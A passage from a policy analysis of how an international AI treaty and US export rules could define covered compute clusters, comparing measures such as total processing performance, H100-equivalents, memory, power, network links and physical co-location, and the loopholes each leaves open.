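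NVIDIA's projections suggest that TPP reflects what a chip can do in training better than a 16-bit count does. The company projects that training a certain very large model would take a quarter as many Rubins as Blackwells, its previous generation of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that the Rubin's 4-bit training speed is 3.5 times Blackwell's, which implies about 10 quadrillion operations per second for Blackwell and a TPP of 40,000. The Rubin's TPP is thus 3.5 times Blackwell's, fairly close to NVIDIA's projected factor of four, while its 16-bit speed is only 1.6 times Blackwell's. This evidence is weak because NVIDIA chose the example to sell chips.

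Officials could calculate a cluster's total processing performance (TPP) by the method already used for export licenses. Under the federal regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, license applicants find the aggregate by adding the TPP of each chip. The 2026 export rule caps the combined TPP of a chip model's exports to China and Macau at half of what US customers have received.

The weakness of TPP is that it treats a 4-bit operation as worth a quarter of a 16-bit one. If developers learn to train equally good models at 4 bits, the score will greatly understate what new chips can do. The draft treaty does not apply this discount to training runs, which it forbids above 10^24 operations. *Article II* of the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires officials to count either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the actual number in the format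 used, whichever is higher. A run of 2 × 10^24 operations at 4 bits would count in full and break the limit, even though it might equal only 5 × 10^23 operations at 16 bits.

The treaty therefore discounts low precision when measuring clusters but not training runs. One Rubin has 8.8 times the TPP of an H100, so it may go unmonitored under a limit of 16 H100s. Yet at 4 bits it can perform 35 quadrillion operations per second, more than the 32 quadrillion of sixteen H100s at 8 bits. This might be a reasonable compromise, because the rule for clusters has to treat many kinds of chip alike and the rule for runs has to prevent evasion. But the drafters should make the choice deliberately, since a monitor who calculates how long a cluster would need for a forbidden run will get different answers depending on which rule they use.

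### H100-equivalents

MIRI's draft sets its limit at 16 H100-equivalents, or a TPP of 253,440. It defines one H100-equivalent as the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 SXM, "990 TFLOP/s in FP16", or a TPP of 15,840. (A TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second, and FP16 is 16-bit floating point.) Specifying SXM matters because NVIDIA also sells a slower H100 on a plug-in card. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty puts one H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit corresponds to between 48 and 160 home computers.

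The "or" in this definition makes no difference for the H100 but a large one for the Rubin, which counts as 4.0 H100-equivalents by its 16-bit speed and 8.8 by its TPP. It takes four Rubins to exceed 16 H100-equivalents by the first measure and two by the second. The draft's definition of a covered cluster resolves this by basing capacity on the sum of each chip's TPP. NVIDIA puts two Rubins on a single board with one ordinary processor. A limit that would allow two full servers of H100s would thus require monitoring of a single current-generation board.

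The number 15,840 appears twice in these definitions, with different meanings. It is the TPP of one H100, which can perform 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second (990 × 16 bits). It is also how many trillion 16-bit operations sixteen H100s can perform per second (990 × 16 chips). The two figures match only because MIRI happened to choose 16 chips as the limit. Mistaking the second figure for a TPP would set the limit at a single H100, because the TPP of sixteen is 253,440.

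The unit also hides differences in memory that matter to the chips' users. The H200, a later NVIDIA model, does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The Rubin has 288 gigabytes per chip but only 33 per H100-equivalent. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could therefore have 330, 800 or 1,410 terabytes of accelerator memory, depending on whether it used Rubins, H100s or H200s.

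The speed of the memory can matter even more than its size. When a model generates text, the chip has to read all the parameters the model uses from memory for every token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters at 8 bits each occupies 100 gigabytes. If it uses all of them for every token, a Rubin, which can read 19.2 terabytes per second, needs about 5 milliseconds to read them once. In that time the chip could do enough arithmetic for about 450 tokens, so if it generates only one, more than 99 percent of its peak capacity goes unused. Operators avoid this by generating many texts at once, but two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents can still differ greatly in how fast they serve users or generate text for reinforcement learning.

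The 2026 export rule reflects this difference. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau gives the H200 as an example that meets both conditions. Declarations under a treaty could also include bandwidth, though bandwidth specifications may be less settled than those for arithmetic. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet listed the Rubin's bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second, with a note that all values may change. The company's later web page lists 19.2 terabytes per second, with the speeds for AI arithmetic unchanged.

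### Accelerator memory

MIRI added its memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes because computing capacity alone understated what small sites could contribute together. Both limits are equivalent to 16 H100 chips.

For other chips, the stricter limit applies. Sixteen H200s are within the limit on computing capacity, but they have 2,256 gigabytes of memory, and the new memory limit allows only nine. The memory limit makes no difference for the Rubin, because two Rubins already exceed the limit on computing capacity, while even four, with 1,152 gigabytes, would be within the memory limit. The amendment thus affects chips with a lot of memory for their speed, including those designed mainly for running models and older or slower ones with ample memory.

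Memory has an advantage over operations per second as a measure of capacity, because the figure doesn't depend on precision or sparsity and the maker has little room to present it flatteringly. Memory also directly limits the size of the model that a group of chips can hold. At 16 bits per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes can hold 640 billion parameters, and at 4 bits it can hold 2.56 trillion. Training needs several times more memory per parameter, because the machines must also store corrections and intermediate results.

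Memory would be a poor measure on its own, because a chip with plenty of memory but slow arithmetic would take years to complete a large training run. A treaty would also have to define which memory counts. A rack of 72 Rubin accelerators has 20.7 terabytes of memory attached to the accelerators and up to 54 terabytes attached to the ordinary processors. NVIDIA's datasheet combines the two as 75 terabytes of "fast-access memory", more than three times the accelerator memory alone.

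MIRI's amended definition refers to "accelerator memory", which should exclude the processors' share. But in explaining the change, MIRI uses the narrower term "high-bandwidth memory", a particular technology that stacks memory chips beside the accelerator. Some accelerators, including those that began as graphics cards for games, use a cheaper type. If a treaty used the narrower term, an operator could fill a hall with these accelerators and declare no memory. The 2026 export rule has better wording for bandwidth. It counts traffic between the chip and all its working memory, whether or not the memory is in the same package, and excludes memory that the chip reaches over its network links if those links already count elsewhere.

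### Electric power

Power is the easiest measure for an outsider to observe. Large data centers need substations, transmission lines and cooling equipment, and the local utility knows how much electricity they use. According to the commentary on *Article V* of the treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power draw.

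The White House order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, already defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that requires more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data generation. The order offers such projects faster permits and financial support, so companies have a reason to show that they exceed the threshold. A treaty that used this definition would need tighter wording, because companies would have a reason to stay below the threshold.

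The words "new load" would be a particular problem because a company could replace all the H100s in an old 100-megawatt building with Rubins and more than triple its capacity without adding any load. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that each H100 uses one kilowatt, including cooling and other equipment, so a 100-megawatt site holds about 100,000 of them. NVIDIA's specifications for a site of the same size give 40,000 Rubins, or 2.5 kilowatts each. Measured by TPP, those Rubins are equal to about 354,000 H100s.

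Any fixed power threshold also corresponds to more computing capacity as chips become more efficient. A treaty that set its threshold at 100 megawatts to cover sites with 100,000 H100s would have to lower it to 28 megawatts to cover sites with the same capacity in Rubins. The 20-megawatt threshold in Senator Sanders's bill corresponds to 20,000 H100s or 8,000 Rubins, and that many Rubins have the capacity of about 71,000 H100s. This change also weakens the argument that large sites are hard to hide, because many ordinary data centers draw 28 megawatts.

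The gain also appears in figures for individual chips, so better cooling doesn't explain it. The comparisons in NVIDIA's datasheet assume 700 watts for a chip of the H100's generation and 1,800 for a Rubin. The newer chip uses 2.6 times the power for 8.8 times the TPP, so it provides about 3.4 times as much TPP per watt. Drafters could account for this trend by lowering a power threshold every year, but they would have to guess how fast chips will improve, which a TPP threshold doesn't require.

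A site's power draw also depends on things that have nothing to do with AI. A site in a hot climate needs more electricity for cooling than one with the same chips in a cold climate, and a building full of web servers may draw as much as a training cluster. Power is therefore better suited to finding sites and checking declarations than to defining what states must declare. If a state declared 10,000 H100s at a site that drew 30 megawatts, inspectors would have good reason to ask what else was there. If the site drew the expected 10 megawatts, they would still have to check the chips, because 4,000 Rubins would draw the same power but have the capacity of 35,000 H100s.

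## When connected chips count as one cluster

A cluster's capacity is the sum of its chips' capacities, so a treaty has to specify which chips to count together. The accelerators in a large city might together exceed any threshold, but nobody could train a model on all of them, because most have no useful connection with each other. Both American texts therefore count machines together only if data center links above a set speed join them. That speed is 100 Gbit/s in the 2023 order and 300 Gbit/s in the 2024 proposal. In MIRI's draft, links totaling more than 25 Gbit/s are enough.

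### The argument for a network test

The reasoning behind such a test has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Dangerous AI capabilities come from large training runs.
2. Large training runs need fast links between accelerators.
3. Fast links therefore mark the clusters that a treaty should cover.

The first premise is mostly true of new models. But a developer can improve an already capable model with a far smaller run, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets a separate "strict post-training threshold" for further training. Some dangers also come from the use of finished models, such as when thousands of copies search for software flaws at once. Those copies hardly need to communicate, so a network test would do little to address this kind of danger.

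There is good evidence for the second premise in conventional training. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a cluster whose hosts each have eight 400 Gbit/s network ports, or 3,200 Gbit/s per host. According to the paper, the bottleneck when hosts exchange corrections is the ratio of a host's computing speed to its network bandwidth. With 3,200 Gbit/s, the hosts could comfortably send corrections while still calculating, unless the model was extremely small. This supports a need for fast links, but not a specific limit of 100 or 300 Gbit/s.

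Developers can also change the training method to suit a slow network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a limit on the links between "pods", which are small groups of chips with fast internal connections. With ordinary methods, the limit would make communication take up more than 99 percent of the training time. If a training task needed one hour of calculation and 99 hours of communication, a method that cut the traffic to a hundredth would finish it in about two hours instead of 100. One such method lets each pod train alone for many steps before the pods combine their results, usually with some loss of efficiency or model quality. The report treats research on such methods as a weakness of bandwidth limits, and names Prime Intellect, an organization that aims to train models across continents.

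The weakness would be more serious if a treaty used link speed to decide what states must declare. In the report's scheme, the pods stay under supervision even if someone finds a way to train a model across them. With a definition based on link speed, the slow links would put the pods outside the treaty.

Large training clusters have fast links, but it doesn't follow that every cluster with fast links is for training. Companies also buy fast networks to serve large models, and laboratories buy them to simulate the weather. If the treaty only requires a declaration, wrongly including these clusters is tolerable, because their owners just have to fill in a form. Missing a cluster that matters would be more serious, and reinforcement learning makes that more likely.

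### Reinforcement learning over slow links

Reinforcement learning can divide its work between two groups of machines. The first runs copies of the model, which generate attempts at a task. The second adjusts the model's parameters based on how the attempts scored and sends the new version back to the first. Only the second group needs the fast network used in conventional training, but generating attempts can take up most of the computing time because the model may write thousands of words for each one.

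A site that only generates text needs to exchange little data with the machines that do the training. As a rough calculation, suppose the site has 20,000 H100s, each generating 1,000 tokens per second at four bytes per token. Its total output is 0.64 Gbit/s, less than an ordinary office connection can carry. If the training machines also needed the probability of each token and other details, the figure might be ten times higher, which is still small. The training machines would also have to send new versions of the model to the site. A version with 100 billion parameters is 200 gigabytes, which would take 16 seconds to arrive over a 100 Gbit/s link, or 64 seconds at 25 Gbit/s, and the site could keep generating text with the old version in the meantime.

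A company could therefore have one training site with 30,000 H100s and seven generating sites with 20,000 each, all joined by 100 Gbit/s links. The 170,000 chips have a combined peak of 1.7 × 10^20 operations per second. Even at a quarter of that speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in about four weeks. But the largest site has a peak of only 3 × 10^19, and no link between the sites is faster than 100 Gbit/s, so the company would not have to report a cluster under either American text.

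The 2024 proposal might still have covered the run through its separate threshold of 10^26 operations for training. The regulation in the Federal Register (2024) defines training as any process by which a model "learns from data using computing power", and gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. A company could argue that a model learns only when its parameters change, and that the generating sites were merely producing data. If officials accepted this, most of the operations would not count toward the run's total, just as most of the chips do not count toward the cluster.

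### Transitive connection as a graph

Because the American texts require only a "transitive" connection, a path through other machines is enough. An official could apply this by drawing a graph with a dot for every host and network switch, and a line for every link faster than the speed threshold. The graph includes switches because hosts in a data center are rarely cabled directly to each other. Any dots connected by a path of lines belong to the same cluster, however long the path.

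Three halls with 40,000 H100s each can serve as an example. At 16 bits, a hall has a peak of about 4 × 10^19 operations per second, well below the American threshold of 10^20. Each hall has a fast internal network, and a single 400 Gbit/s link joins each pair of halls. Since 400 is above both American limits, the graph has one connected group of 120,000 H100s with a peak of 1.2 × 10^20, and the owner has to report it. (Under the 2023 order, the halls would also have to be in a single data center.)

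Any two of the three links would have the same effect, because the two halls without a direct link would still be connected through the third. If the company removed two links, one hall would stand alone and the other two would form a cluster of 80,000 H100s, which is below the threshold.

The links that decide whether halls of this size count as one cluster have little capacity per chip. A 400 Gbit/s link shared among 40,000 chips gives each one 10 Mbit/s, less than many home internet connections. Small H100 clusters generally connect every chip at 400 Gbit/s, according to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry. That is 40,000 times as much. Such a link is also not hard to obtain. IEEE ComSoc's *KT’s 800 Gbps “AI-Dedicated Lines” for AI Data-Center Interconnects* reports that the Korean telecom company KT sells 400 and 800 Gbit/s lines between AI data centers.

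Whether the three halls could usefully train a model together depends on how often they exchange corrections. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, so one step on 10 million tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model takes 6 × 10^18 operations. At half their peak speed, the halls would finish the calculation in a tenth of a second. In conventional training, they would then need four seconds to send each other 200 gigabytes of corrections. The chips would be idle about 98 percent of the time, so the company would do better to use one hall. If the halls exchanged corrections only once in 100 steps, as newer methods allow, they would calculate for ten seconds and communicate for four. The graph test therefore gives the wrong answer for conventional training and a defensible one for newer methods, both by accident, because it does not account for the number of chips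 that share a link.

The test can also fail in the other direction. If the company replaced each 400 Gbit/s link with twenty 100 Gbit/s links, the halls could exchange data five times as fast. But no single link would exceed either limit, so the graph would have no lines between the halls.

### Per port, per link or in total

Whether the twenty links escape depends on what officials measure. The limit in the American texts could apply to one port on a machine, one link between two machines, or all the links together, and in one direction or both. A link sold as 200 Gbit/s carries that much each way at the same time. For a host with eight 200 Gbit/s ports, the results under the 2024 limit are as follows:

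| What officials measure | Speed | Over 300 Gbit/s? |
|---|---|---|
| One port, one direction | 200 Gbit/s | No |
| One port, both directions | 400 Gbit/s | Yes |
| Whole host, one direction | 1,600 Gbit/s | Yes |
| Whole host, both directions | 3,200 Gbit/s | Yes |

The drafters probably intended the reading in the top row, because manufacturers quote speeds this way. It is also the easiest reading to exploit. Operators can configure many 800 Gbit/s ports to run as eight separate 100 Gbit/s links without losing capacity. If a treaty counted each link separately, they could change a cluster's legal status just by changing the port settings.

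The total in MIRI's draft closes this loophole, at the cost of catching large office networks as well.

A treaty should also specify the network's rated speed, as it would for arithmetic, because an operator could get a low reading in a test by sending small messages. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* notes that network equipment reaches its full bandwidth only with large messages, so training software collects many small corrections in a buffer and sends them together.

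### Bandwidth across the narrowest cut

Bisection bandwidth, a measure used by network engineers, comes closer to what training needs. To find it, they divide a cluster's machines into two equal halves, add up the bandwidth of every link between the halves, and take the smallest total that any such division gives. Replacing one link with several slower ones of the same combined bandwidth doesn't change the result. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) calls bisection bandwidth the "dominant determinant" of how well distributed training scales. Two equal halls joined by one 400 Gbit/s link have a bisection bandwidth of 400 Gbit/s, while joining them with twenty 100 Gbit/s links instead would give 2,000 Gbit/s.

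However, this measure fails for the three halls. An equal division puts 60,000 chips on each side, so it has to cut through at least one hall. Inside a hall, every chip has a 400 Gbit/s connection, so about 20,000 of these connections cross the cut, with a total bandwidth of 8 million Gbit/s. The halls would look like a very well connected cluster because the equal division misses the low-bandwidth connections between them.

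*A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* also gives a formula that allows cuts into equal or unequal parts. Under this formula, the narrowest cut separates one hall from the other two and crosses two links, or 800 Gbit/s. But in a well-connected cluster of any size, the narrowest cut may separate one host from all the others. If that host has eight 400 Gbit/s ports, the cut crosses 3,200 Gbit/s. This is only four times the figure for the halls, although the halls can barely work together and the well-connected cluster is excellent for training.

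Dividing the bandwidth across a cut by the number of accelerators on its smaller side fixes this. The hall then has 800 Gbit/s for 40,000 accelerators, or 20 Mbit/s each, and the host has 3,200 Gbit/s for eight, or 400 Gbit/s each, which is 20,000 times as much. A treaty could count two groups of accelerators as one cluster unless some cut between them had less than, say, 1 Gbit/s per accelerator.

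A limit of that kind would have to be well below the speeds inside a hall, because some links within a large cluster are slower than others. SemiAnalysis describes clusters of 100,000 H100s as "islands" with high bandwidth inside each island and lower bandwidth between them. A uniform network would be very expensive because it would need extra layers of switches and optical equipment. If the links between islands provided an eighth of the internal speed, each chip would have 50 Gbit/s to other islands. Under a limit of 1 Gbit/s per chip, the islands would then count as one cluster, while the three halls would still count as separate clusters. A limit of 100 Gbit/s per chip would split one of the largest training clusters in the world into four smaller ones.

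The treaty could presume that all the chips at a site belong to one cluster and let the operator argue otherwise. An operator who claimed that two halls were separate would have to identify the boundary between them, and inspectors would add up the links that crossed it. Inspectors would not have to find the narrowest cut in an arbitrary network themselves, which is a hard computing problem. They also would not have to learn how the network inside either hall was arranged, which many companies treat as a trade secret.

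A treaty could also set the bandwidth limit per unit of computing capacity instead of per chip. The AMD paper supports this, since it identifies the ratio of computing speed to bandwidth as the bottleneck. A Rubin has 8.8 times the total processing performance of an H100. With the same 400 Gbit/s port, it has 45 Gbit/s per H100-equivalent, so it would spend more of its time waiting for data in the same kind of training run. A limit per H100-equivalent would account for this as chips improve.

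If a treaty applied such a ratio to whole clusters, a company might escape coverage by making its cluster bigger, because doubling the accelerators on an existing network halves the bandwidth available to each. The ratio is safer as a test of whether to count two groups of accelerators together. A company that doubled both groups would lower the ratio between them, but it would also bring each group closer to the capacity threshold on its own.

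None of these measures determines how much bandwidth should make connected chips count as one cluster. The proposed threshold of 1 Gbit/s per accelerator would count the three halls as separate clusters, even though they could train a model together by exchanging corrections once every 100 steps. The treaty body would have to lower the threshold as such methods improved. Even a very low threshold might be too high to cover chips that work together to generate text for reinforcement learning.

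### How export controls counted connected processors

US export officials faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they had to rate computers with many processors. From August 1991 to April 2006, they used a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the rule that introduced its successor, gives the formula for a machine with n processors:

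CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

Each TP is the theoretical performance of one processor, with the fastest first, and each C is a discount for how that processor connects to the rest. Processors that share memory usually count at 75 percent. For those that communicate over data channels, the discount has two parts. One is 0.75 up to the 32nd processor, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that. The other is an interconnect factor, k:

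k = S ÷ 20 megabytes per second, up to a maximum of 1

S is the sum of the maximum data rates of all channels connected to the processor, or to a group of processors that share memory. This wording is clearer than the wording in the American AI texts because it specifies a total for each processor.

Suppose a machine had 64 processors of 40 MTOPS each. Simple addition gives 2,560 MTOPS. With channels of 20 megabytes per second or more, k is 1 and the machine's CTP is 1,738. With channels half as fast, k is 0.5 and the CTP falls to 889. (For processors above 50 MTOPS, the formula did not apply k to the second through the twelfth.)

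The numbers are out of date. Twenty megabytes per second is 0.16 Gbit/s, so k would be 1 for any modern AI cluster. The discount for large numbers of processors would remove about 70 percent of the counted capacity of 100,000 equal chips, although companies now train AI models on that many.

The gradual discount is still worth considering because, under a fixed speed limit, a small change to a link can add an entire hall to the count or remove it. If the three halls counted under a rule like k, with chips counting in full at 1 Gbit/s per accelerator, the first hall would count in full and the other two, linked at 20 Mbit/s per accelerator, would count at 2 percent each. The total would equal 41,600 H100s. Replacing the 400 Gbit/s links with 200 Gbit/s ones would lower the total only to 40,800, so the company would have little reason to do it.

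In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinates export controls, agreed to a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), and in 2006 the United States replaced CTP with it. APP multiplies each processor's peak rate of 64-bit operations by 0.9 for vector processors, which perform one operation on a whole list of numbers, and by 0.3 for others, then adds up the results. It has no factor for the connections between processors.

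Officials had considered formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the alternatives to CTP either raised "definitional problems" or required even more proprietary data from vendors. It was judging several proposals together, including a simple count of processors, so it is unclear which difficulty ruled out interconnect measures. Both difficulties would apply to an AI treaty, though checking a single boundary between halls would need less data than rating a whole network.

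The formula left out bandwidth, but exporters still needed to know which processors to add together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) made this depend on the kind of network. Exporters had to add up all the nodes of a machine with a proprietary high-performance network, such as IBM's HPS, but counted only the fastest node of a cluster on a standard network, such as Ethernet or InfiniBand.

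Two of the guide's examples use processors rated at 0.00156 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second after the adjustment). The first is an Ethernet cluster with four processors in each node. Its APP is 0.00624 whether it has one node or a thousand, which is less than 1 percent of the licensing threshold of 0.75. The second is a Cray XT3, a supercomputer with its own network. With 4,096 processors, its APP is 6.39, more than eight times the threshold.

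This made some sense for export control. Anyone could build a cluster from standard parts, so restricting American sales would have achieved little. The Bureau pointed to Chinese machines of this type among the 500 fastest in the world. A treaty body, however, wants to know which clusters exist, including those built from parts anyone can buy. Most large AI clusters now use InfiniBand or Ethernet, so under the 2006 guidance a cluster of 100,000 H100s would score the same as a single server.

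The same regulators did control some connecting equipment separately. *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US export control list after the 2006 change, includes equipment specially designed to connect computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second (10 Gbit/s). But it exempts "network access controllers", which include interfaces to local area networks, the kind people used to build clusters from standard parts.

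### The limit of 2022 on chip links

Interconnect speed returned to export law in October 2022, as a property of single chips. Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) restricted sales to China of chips that both scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and had a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The score was trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length, the forerunner of total processing performance (TPP). The transfer rate counted traffic in both directions across all the chip's inputs and outputs, except traffic with memory. Six 400 Gbit/s ports, counted both ways, add up to the 600-gigabyte threshold.

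Because a chip had to meet both conditions, a manufacturer could escape the rule by slowing only the links. NVIDIA did so within weeks. It sold Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip, and later the H800, a version of the H100:

| Chip | Score (16-bit) | Chip-to-chip links, gigabytes per second | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
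| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not restricted | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | Not restricted | Restricted |

The H800 kept all of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic but less than half of its link speed, which was still enough for serious training. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which it released in December 2024, on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, though its engineers had to design their software around the slower links.

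By October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that some unrestricted chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that a new rule "removes 'interconnect bandwidth' as a parameter". Under that rule, the strictest controls applied to a data center chip if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is roughly the TPP per square millimeter of silicon. The Bureau added the density test to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many smaller chips.

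Even the rule that dropped the limit is inconsistent about it. When a commenter asked how to calculate a transfer rate over all inputs and outputs, the Bureau replied that it was keeping the parameter and had rewritten the technical notes for clarity. But the new limits described later in the same document include only TPP and performance density.

If a treaty covered only chips joined by fast links, cluster owners would have the same choice that NVIDIA had in 2022. They could keep all their accelerators but avoid coverage by slowing the connections between groups, then speed them up again when inspectors were not looking. The risk is smaller if a network test can only add chips to a cluster. The treaty would first count all the capacity in one place, however it is cabled, then use links to decide whether to include chips elsewhere. Slowing a link could then keep two places from being counted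 together, but it could not exempt a hall large enough to be covered alone.

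## Co-location: room, building or campus

A treaty that counts all the computing capacity in one place has to define what counts as one place. Neither the 2023 executive order nor MIRI's draft defines how far "physically co-located" extends, so the phrase could mean a room, a building, a fenced campus or an industrial park.

Even if a treaty defined clusters entirely by their networks, inspectors would need a physical boundary. They would need to know where to go, and they would need a right of entry with a clear limit. The boundary would also protect neighbors, because a company on the next plot could turn inspectors away. It would make violations easier to prove as well, because inspectors who found accelerators outside every declared perimeter wouldn't have to establish what those accelerators were connected to.

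Lawmakers and regulators have drawn boundaries of this kind for supercomputers, data centers, chip factories, sources of air pollution and nuclear sites. Their methods give very different results when applied to the same buildings.

### The supercomputer envelope

US export law defines a supercomputer partly by its volume. According to *Definitions of Terms*, the glossary of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), it is a computing system with a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, "within a 41,600 ft3 or smaller envelope". A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second. BIS introduced the definition in October 2022 to restrict supplies for Chinese machines that could help design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Simulating such weapons requires precise arithmetic, so the definition uses 64-bit and 32-bit operations instead of the shorter formats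 common in AI.

A note to the definition explains where the volume comes from. It assumes racks that measure 4 by 4 feet and are 6.5 feet high, so the envelope covers

41,600 ÷ 6.5 = 6,400 square feet of floor.

That is a room 80 feet square, with space for 400 such racks side by side with no aisles. The envelope may include empty space between racks and extend over adjacent floors of a building.

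This test was hard to meet in 2022. NVIDIA's A100, then the most common chip in large AI clusters, can perform 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so reaching 100 petaflops took about 5,100 chips. At four eight-chip servers per rack, they filled 160 racks. The envelope had room for 200 if aisles took up half the floor. NVIDIA's later Blackwell racks hold 72 chips each, and 35 of these racks reach both the 64-bit and the 32-bit thresholds while taking up about a sixth of that space.

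The capacity that fits inside the envelope has grown even faster for AI arithmetic:

| 200 racks in 6,400 square feet | Chips | H100-equivalents by TPP | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, four servers per rack | 6,400 | 6,400 | 6 megawatts |
| Rubin, 72 chips per rack | 14,400 | 127,000 | 36 megawatts |

One room of Rubin chips therefore has more capacity than either of the two neighboring buildings with 60,000 H100s used to test the written definitions. A treaty that used a fixed volume would have to revise it as often as it would revise a power threshold.

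The definition does not fully settle how to draw the envelope. An operator could try to avoid being covered by spreading the racks out. With a limit of 35 Blackwell racks, the definition would cover one rack per 183 square feet and nothing sparser. But the note says only that the envelope "may include" empty floor. If an official could leave out the aisles and draw the envelope tightly around the racks, spreading them out would achieve little.

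Some supercomputers are too large to fit inside the envelope. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has more than ten times the required capacity but covers about 7,300 square feet. The sensible reading is that a machine qualifies if any part of it that fits in the envelope has enough capacity. That test can establish that a supercomputer is present, but not where it ends or whether a hall with room for five envelopes contains one supercomputer or five.

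The export definition has one advantage over MIRI's wording. It applies to a "system", which BIS defines as a combination of items that "operate together to perform a function", so the computers of two tenants who happened to rent space in the same room would not together count as one supercomputer.

### One structure or a group of structures

European law takes the building as its starting point. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report the energy and water use of every data center whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Reports are due every May, and the system is one of the few for declaring data centers that is already in operation.

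The regulation's preamble allows a data center to consist of "one structure or a group of structures". It also describes a data center park or campus as a facility that houses more than one data center, each of which needs its own report. But the regulation gives no test for distinguishing a data center with several buildings from a campus with several data centers. Suppose a company has three neighboring buildings with 400 kilowatts of equipment each. The company must report them if they count as one data center, because they have 1,200 kilowatts in total, but not if they count as three, because each is then below the threshold.

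Other European texts have the same gap. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive also refers to "structures, or groups of structures", according to *Data centre service*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency. The directive's definition adds all the facilities for power distribution and environmental control, so a cooling plant in a separate building would be part of the data center it serves. The UK government plans to regulate the security of data center services from 1 megawatt upward, or from 10 megawatts for companies that run a data center only for themselves. The UK definition requires a physical structure that contains a data hall and supporting infrastructure. Under that definition, a campus with one power supply and five halls in five buildings could count as one structure with outbuildings or as five separate structures.

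The EU regulation is more precise about a data center that occupies only part of a building. If the building has another main purpose, such as offices, the operator counts only the computer rooms and the equipment they need. If a cooling system serves the whole building, the operator counts a share of the system's floor area based on the computer rooms' power demand. A treaty could borrow this rule for universities and hospitals. A university with a cluster in its physics building would declare the machine room and the cooling plant, and inspectors would have no right to inspect the lecture halls.

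Under the regulation, however, an operator reports a data center's location only as the code of its municipality or similar local unit. That is enough for energy statistics, but it would not give inspectors an address. A treaty body would need coordinates and a site plan. The European Commission and national governments keep the figures for individual data centers confidential and publish only national and EU totals. A treaty body could keep its declarations just as confidential.

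### Buildings joined by a bridge

US officials applied their restrictions on selling equipment to advanced chip factories in China building by building. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) used export law's existing definition of a "facility", "a building or outdoor area" where people use an item for a particular purpose. Each building was therefore a separate facility, even if several shared a campus, address and owner. If one building made advanced chips and its neighbor made older ones, only the first was restricted. A building with both kinds of production line was restricted as a whole.

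This rule was easy to apply, but a factory could extend across two buildings. SemiAnalysis described two factories of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, joined by a bridge with an automated overhead track that carried wafers between them. For production purposes, they had one continuous cleanroom. Under the 2022 answer they still counted as two facilities, so a supplier could have sold equipment to the less advanced one.

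The Bureau changed its approach in a December 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024). Suppliers must now treat two buildings as a single facility if one makes advanced chips and a "bridge, tunnel, or other connection" joins them. This presumption holds until the owner or the supplier requests and receives a written opinion from the Bureau that the production in question is not advanced.

The wafer bridge resembles the links between data halls, since both carry half-finished work from one building to another. But "other connection" would be hard to apply to data centers. Almost every building on a campus shares cable ducts with its neighbors, and fiber joins buildings in different cities, so a rule that counted any cable would merge facilities hundreds of kilometers apart. A rule that counted only passages for people or goods would miss the connection that matters for training. The bridge rule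 works for chip factories because wafers have to travel through a clean, enclosed space, which restricts the distance. Data can travel without one, so a treaty would need a separate limit on distance.

The Bureau's way of handling doubtful cases is easier to transfer, because a presumption that the operator can rebut would work as well for neighboring buildings as it does for networks.

### Adjacent land under common control

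The US Clean Air Act regulates large sources of pollution more strictly than small ones, so companies have long had a reason to divide one plant into several on paper. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded with a definition in three parts. Under its permit regulations, polluting activities form a single source if they

- belong to the same industrial grouping, according to the first two digits of a standard industry code
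- are on "contiguous or adjacent properties"
- are under the control of the same person, or of persons under common control.

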